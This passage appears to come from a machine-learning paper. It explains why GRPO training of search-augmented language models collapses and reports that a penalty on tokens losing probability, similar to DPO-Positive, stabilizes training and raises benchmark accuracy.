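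Both harmful properties were present. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalized those good searches along with the wrong answers. The model also had to continue from search results it had not written, which made its own next words less probable. Such a model is therefore only partly on-policy, because it samples its own words in a context that comes from elsewhere.

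During this collapse, the model's distributions became flatter and it started to produce random tokens. This did not look like the squeezing effect, which makes distributions sharper.

MRT may have worked well in translation partly because its reward, BLEU, gives partial credit. A translation with one wrong word scores close to the best candidate, so MRT hardly pushes it down. A right-or-wrong check gives an almost correct answer the same score as nonsense. Training one mathematics model with GRPO on graded rewards and another on binary rewards would show how much partial credit matters.

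To stop the collapse, the search experiments used a penalty that applies when a step of the model's response, such as a search query, becomes less probable than under the previous version of the model. The penalty covers only the tokens that lost probability, and only in responses with at least average reward. All four models then trained stably. At the best checkpoint before collapse in an ordinary GRPO run, the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks was 33.6% for the smaller instruction-tuned model and 39.6% for the larger one. With the penalty, these averages rose to 44.1% and 48.3%.

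The penalty works on the same principle as DPO-Positive, but it compares the model with a recent version of itself instead of a fixed starting point. Its success is good evidence that falling probability drives the collapse, although any term that makes the model change more slowly might have helped somewhat. A penalty weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from step 200 to about step 220, but with a weight of 0.2 the model did not collapse.
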